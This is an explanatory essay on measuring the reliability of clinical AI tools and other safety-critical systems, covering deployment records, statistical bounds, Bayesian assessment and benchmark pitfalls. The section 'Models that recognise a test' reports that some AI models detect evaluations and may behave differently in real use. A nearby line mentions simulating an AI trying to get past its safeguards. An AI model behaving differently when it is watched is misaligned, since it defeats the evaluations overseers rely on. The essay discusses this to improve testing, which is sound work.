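The most common finding is a gap between a system's figures before and after deployment, and it often appears at once. This happened in Minnesota and also in London, where Google's mammography AI flagged so many women in its first two weeks that the researchers changed the threshold. El Arab and colleagues describe a third case, in which a model for a kidney condition in children did markedly worse in its first silent trial. Kopanitsa's four systems declined more gradually, with AUROCs falling by no more than 0.03 in the first six months and further after that. A short trial before launch would probably have caught the problems in the first three cases but not in Kopanitsa's.

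Several studies also suggest that a system can keep ranking patients well after its calibration worsens. Kopanitsa's systems A and B are examples. Another is a study of cancer survival prediction by Chi and colleagues (2022), cited by El Arab and colleagues, in which calibration worsened while ranking stayed fairly stable. Large differences in false alarms also recur across fracture detectors, haemorrhage detectors and mammography. But specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity when most patients are healthy, so researchers may be better at noticing when specificity varies.

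Performance also stayed stable in Minnesota, in the Dutch blood culture tool and, at least for ranking, in Kopanitsa's system C. These systems did different jobs, and there are too few of them to say what they had in common. A stable system can still be wrong from the start. Conteh and colleagues cite a widely used American algorithm that systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were, an error that a chart of overall accuracy over time might never show.

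Kopanitsa's most practical finding is that missing inputs and late data tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than changes in patients' demographics did, and were visible before the outcomes arrived. The result held when Kopanitsa left out each of the four systems in turn. But all four depended on the same organisation's records and working practices, so a single change there could have affected several of them at once.

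## What a record can prove and what needs a controlled test

Records from use have revealed problems that tests before launch missed, but a hospital buying its first AI tool has no record of its own. It has to rely on controlled tests, in which someone chooses the cases in advance. Benchmarks are the most common kind.

| Question | System biography | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the tool on this clinic's cases? | Measures this directly, if the outcomes are reasonably complete | Good evidence only if the test cases resemble the clinic's |
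| Is it getting worse? | New entries can show a change | No evidence until someone repeats the test |
| How does it handle rare cases? | Contains very few of them | Testers can collect hundreds |
| What happens under new conditions? | No evidence until the conditions change | Testers can create some of the conditions |
| Can an attacker fool it? | Shows only attacks that someone noticed | Testers can try the attacks they think of |
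| Which of two tools is better? | Weak evidence, unless both tools saw the same cases | Testers can give both tools the same cases |
| Is it safe to start using? | Doesn't exist yet | Often the main evidence |

### Three thousand clean cases

Suppose a tool handles 3,000 cases without an error. Its error rate could be zero, or the clinic could have been lucky. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance is only 5%:

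(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3,000 error-free cases support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten cases, the exact bound is 26%, whereas the rule of three gives 30%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom reported series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations could still have a death rate of 5%.

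A single error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that the clinic would have noticed every error. If only half of all errors come to light, 3,000 cases with no known error support an error rate below 1 in 500. Sensitivity depends only on the cancer cases, so to show that a tool misses fewer than one cancer in 1,000, a clinic needs 3,000 cancers without a miss. With 1,000 women a month and a prevalence of 1%, collecting that many would take 25 years.

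The clinic also can't pick its best stretch of cases as evidence, because a tool that makes an error once in 1,000 cases on average has about an 80% chance of an error-free run of 3,000 somewhere in its first 30,000.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this demand isn't absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

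They then ask what someone should believe about a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If that person starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance that the system survives another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion without one. That would take one system about 114,000 years, or 1,000 copies in constant use about 114 years.

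Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, by the 40th failure the program had been tested for 22 times as long as it could then be expected to run, on average, before failing again. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic message still held. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because what is feasible depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers allowed far more simulated testing, but this raised doubts about whether the simulation and its answers could be trusted.

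### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the system, but engineers usually know something about a system before it runs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this knowledge can help. It starts from the RAND Corporation's calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

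A Bayesian assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates it as the car drives more miles. A full prior is hard to justify, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only a few beliefs and then use the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car is already 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% to a death rate just high enough to make the car too dangerous.

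The odds that the car is safe are then 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171. The table gives the miles needed, and its last column is calculated from the same formulas.

| Approach | No deaths | One death |
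|---|---|---|
| Without a prior | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% confident beforehand | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10% confident beforehand | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

One death has such a large effect because the assessor believes a safe car could be almost perfect, with as few as one death per million billion miles. A death is then strong evidence that the car isn't safe.

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the assessor's earlier confidence, so it is only as sound as the reasons for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly argued that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a million must more or less believe the claim already.

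*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to systems that can fail in two ways, using the example of a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. Suppose the monitor makes one error. If the log doesn't show which kind, a cautious assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further error-free cases. If the log shows that the error was a false alarm, an assessor with the same beliefs can never regain it, because the least favourable prior is now one in which a good monitor never gives false alarms. The less detailed log therefore leads a cautious assessor to a more optimistic conclusion. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error avoids this permanent loss of confidence.

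### What "proven in use" depends on

Engineers sometimes call a component "proven in use" if it has a long enough history of working. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), the component must have worked in conditions like those it will face, and its users must have recorded every failure and all the time it was in use. If someone fixes a bug, the result usually counts as a different component.

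One of their two examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its maiden flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, so engineers tested it less thoroughly. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the software to convert. More flights of Ariane 4 wouldn't have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 followed a different path.

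The other example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate very roughly that the machines had treated 50,000 patients before the first overdose. By the rule of three, 50,000 treatments without an overdose support the claim that the overdose rate is below about 1 in 17,000. The eventual rate was about six in 100,000, which is also about 1 in 17,000.

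One of the Therac-25's faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger grew as they became more skilled, with no change to the software. The danger from an AI tool could grow in a similar way if its users gradually learned to give it harder cases or to check its outputs less.

The driving record of one version can sometimes count towards the next. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough in the example with 90% confidence, and its maker then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The same figures apply if the car stays the same but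 moves to another city.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the original car because the assessor had good reasons to think the original car was safe, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. A clinic whose supplier releases an update without explaining it may be in a similar position.

### What testers can arrange

If a condition occurs in one case in 10,000, a record needs ten million cases to contain 1,000 examples. A clinic with 1,000 cases a month would take more than 800 years to record that many cases. Testers can instead gather 1,000 examples from many hospitals and measure within days how often the tool misses the condition.

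But they can't learn from those examples how common the condition is in the clinic. If the tool misses 30% of the examples and the record shows that the condition occurs in one case in 10,000, the clinic should expect about three misses per 100,000 cases. This estimate assumes that the collected examples are as difficult as ordinary ones, but examples from textbooks and teaching collections may be unusually clear.

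Testers can also look for weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. The rule of three assumes that the cases weren't chosen to cause errors, so 3,000 clean cases provide no such bound on an attacker's chance of success. Someone who finds one altered image that fools a tool can keep sending it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions one kind of test in which researchers simulate an AI model that is trying to get past its safeguards. A good result is reassuring only about the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

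Testers can also give two products identical cases. Records from two hospitals can't replace this test. In an invented example, each hospital has 200 cancers, some of them hard to see.

| | Hospital 1, product X | Hospital 2, product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cancers found | 162 of 180 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Faint cancers found | 10 of 20 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| True sensitivity | 172 of 200 (86%) | 155 of 200 (78%) |
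| Misses the hospital learns about | 14 of 28 | 45 of 45 |
| Sensitivity in the record | 172 of 186 (92%) | 155 of 200 (78%) |

Product Y is better at finding both kinds of cancer, but appears 14 points worse. Just over half of the gap arises because the hospitals' case mixes differ, and the rest because Hospital 1 never hears about half of its misses. Standardising could correct for case mix if both hospitals graded faintness the same way, but it could not correct for the unreported misses. The hospitals may also use different thresholds, scanners and definitions of cancer.

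Using the same cases also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose X finds 850 out of 1,000 cancers and Y finds 870 out of 1,000. If the cancers were different, the standard error of the difference of two percentage points would be about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the cancers were the same, and X found ten that Y missed while Y found 30 that X missed, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and Y would be clearly better.

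### Leaks, errors and saturation

Controlled tests have weaknesses too, and FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, illustrates several of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed it to be very hard for AI. When Epoch added the most difficult part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

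Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that the test can no longer distinguish the best models from each other. The score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. If the next model got all 41 right, the result wouldn't show whether it was slightly or vastly better.

The two scores also come from different sets of problems, because Epoch released a revised version in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. A benchmark's "known answers" can therefore need revising, like the diagnoses in a clinic's record. But errors in the old version can explain at most a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

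Another danger is that a model has seen the answers during training. This was a concern with FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest, so it could compare a model's results on the two groups. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives corresponding scores of 25% and 55% for a later model. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see, but both models did worse on them, so there was no sign of a leak. However, the withheld problems may have been easier, which could hide a small leak.

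A right answer can also come from the wrong method. FrontierMath marks only the final answer, and according to the report for QbitAI, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. A hospital has a similar problem if a tool classifies images by recognising which hospital they came from instead of the disease.

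The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two tests may also have used different puzzles. A buyer who installs the model with other software shouldn't assume either figure will apply.

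### Models that recognise a test

Vadlamani and colleagues give two older examples of companies accused of gaming tests. In the 1990s Pendragon, which made the CaffeineMark speed test, disputed Sun Microsystems' results on it. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them.

AI models may behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. In their 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues write that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. This is a reason to doubt test scores, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or which tests it affects. It probably matters more for tests of safe behaviour than for tests of ability to solve hard problems, because a model can't usually solve a problem just by recognising that it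 is being tested.

A system biography is less exposed to this problem because its cases are real. An organisation could also mix test cases with known answers into its ordinary work, in the same format and at the same times. If the model did well on an obvious test but badly on similar hidden cases, the organisation would have reason to distrust the obvious test's result. It would have to keep the hidden cases out of patients' records and make sure nobody acted on them.

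### Questions that nobody can answer yet

One way to prevent leaks is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a set of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in results reported that September, so the benchmark was far from saturated.

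Forecasting benchmarks use questions about the future, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The AI gives a probability, and the organisers score it once the outcome is known. In a system biography, the AI also gives its output before the outcome is known, but the organisers of a benchmark choose the questions and can give every AI the same ones, so the results can be used to compare systems.

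Scoring predictions also requires waiting for their outcomes. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes new questions from prediction markets and databases of economic and other statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) says that a new model needs about 50 days of forecasts before its score is reliable. When it was published, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, were still ahead of every model.

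Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the humans answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AIs have been answering different ones since. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but this is much like comparing the records of two hospitals that treated different patients. On questions from prediction markets, one ForecastBench leaderboard still had the superforecasters ahead by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many AI systems entering, one might eventually pass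 the human score by chance.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the first problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, scored in points per question. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
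|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.935. This implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could be about six points better, but a gap as large as the 20 points in 2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, which is better than the team score might suggest.

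Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast directly. Hospitals have the same difficulty when staff act on a warning, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient otherwise.

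A forecasting benchmark can't show how well a tool will read a particular clinic's films, but the clinic can use the same design. It could send every new film to two tools for a year, hide both outputs from staff and score them when the diagnoses arrive. Both tools would be tested on the same local cases, and neither could have been trained on the diagnoses. The clinic would need to check a random sample of the cases that both tools cleared for missed cancers, and after a year it might still have too few cancers to tell two good tools apart.
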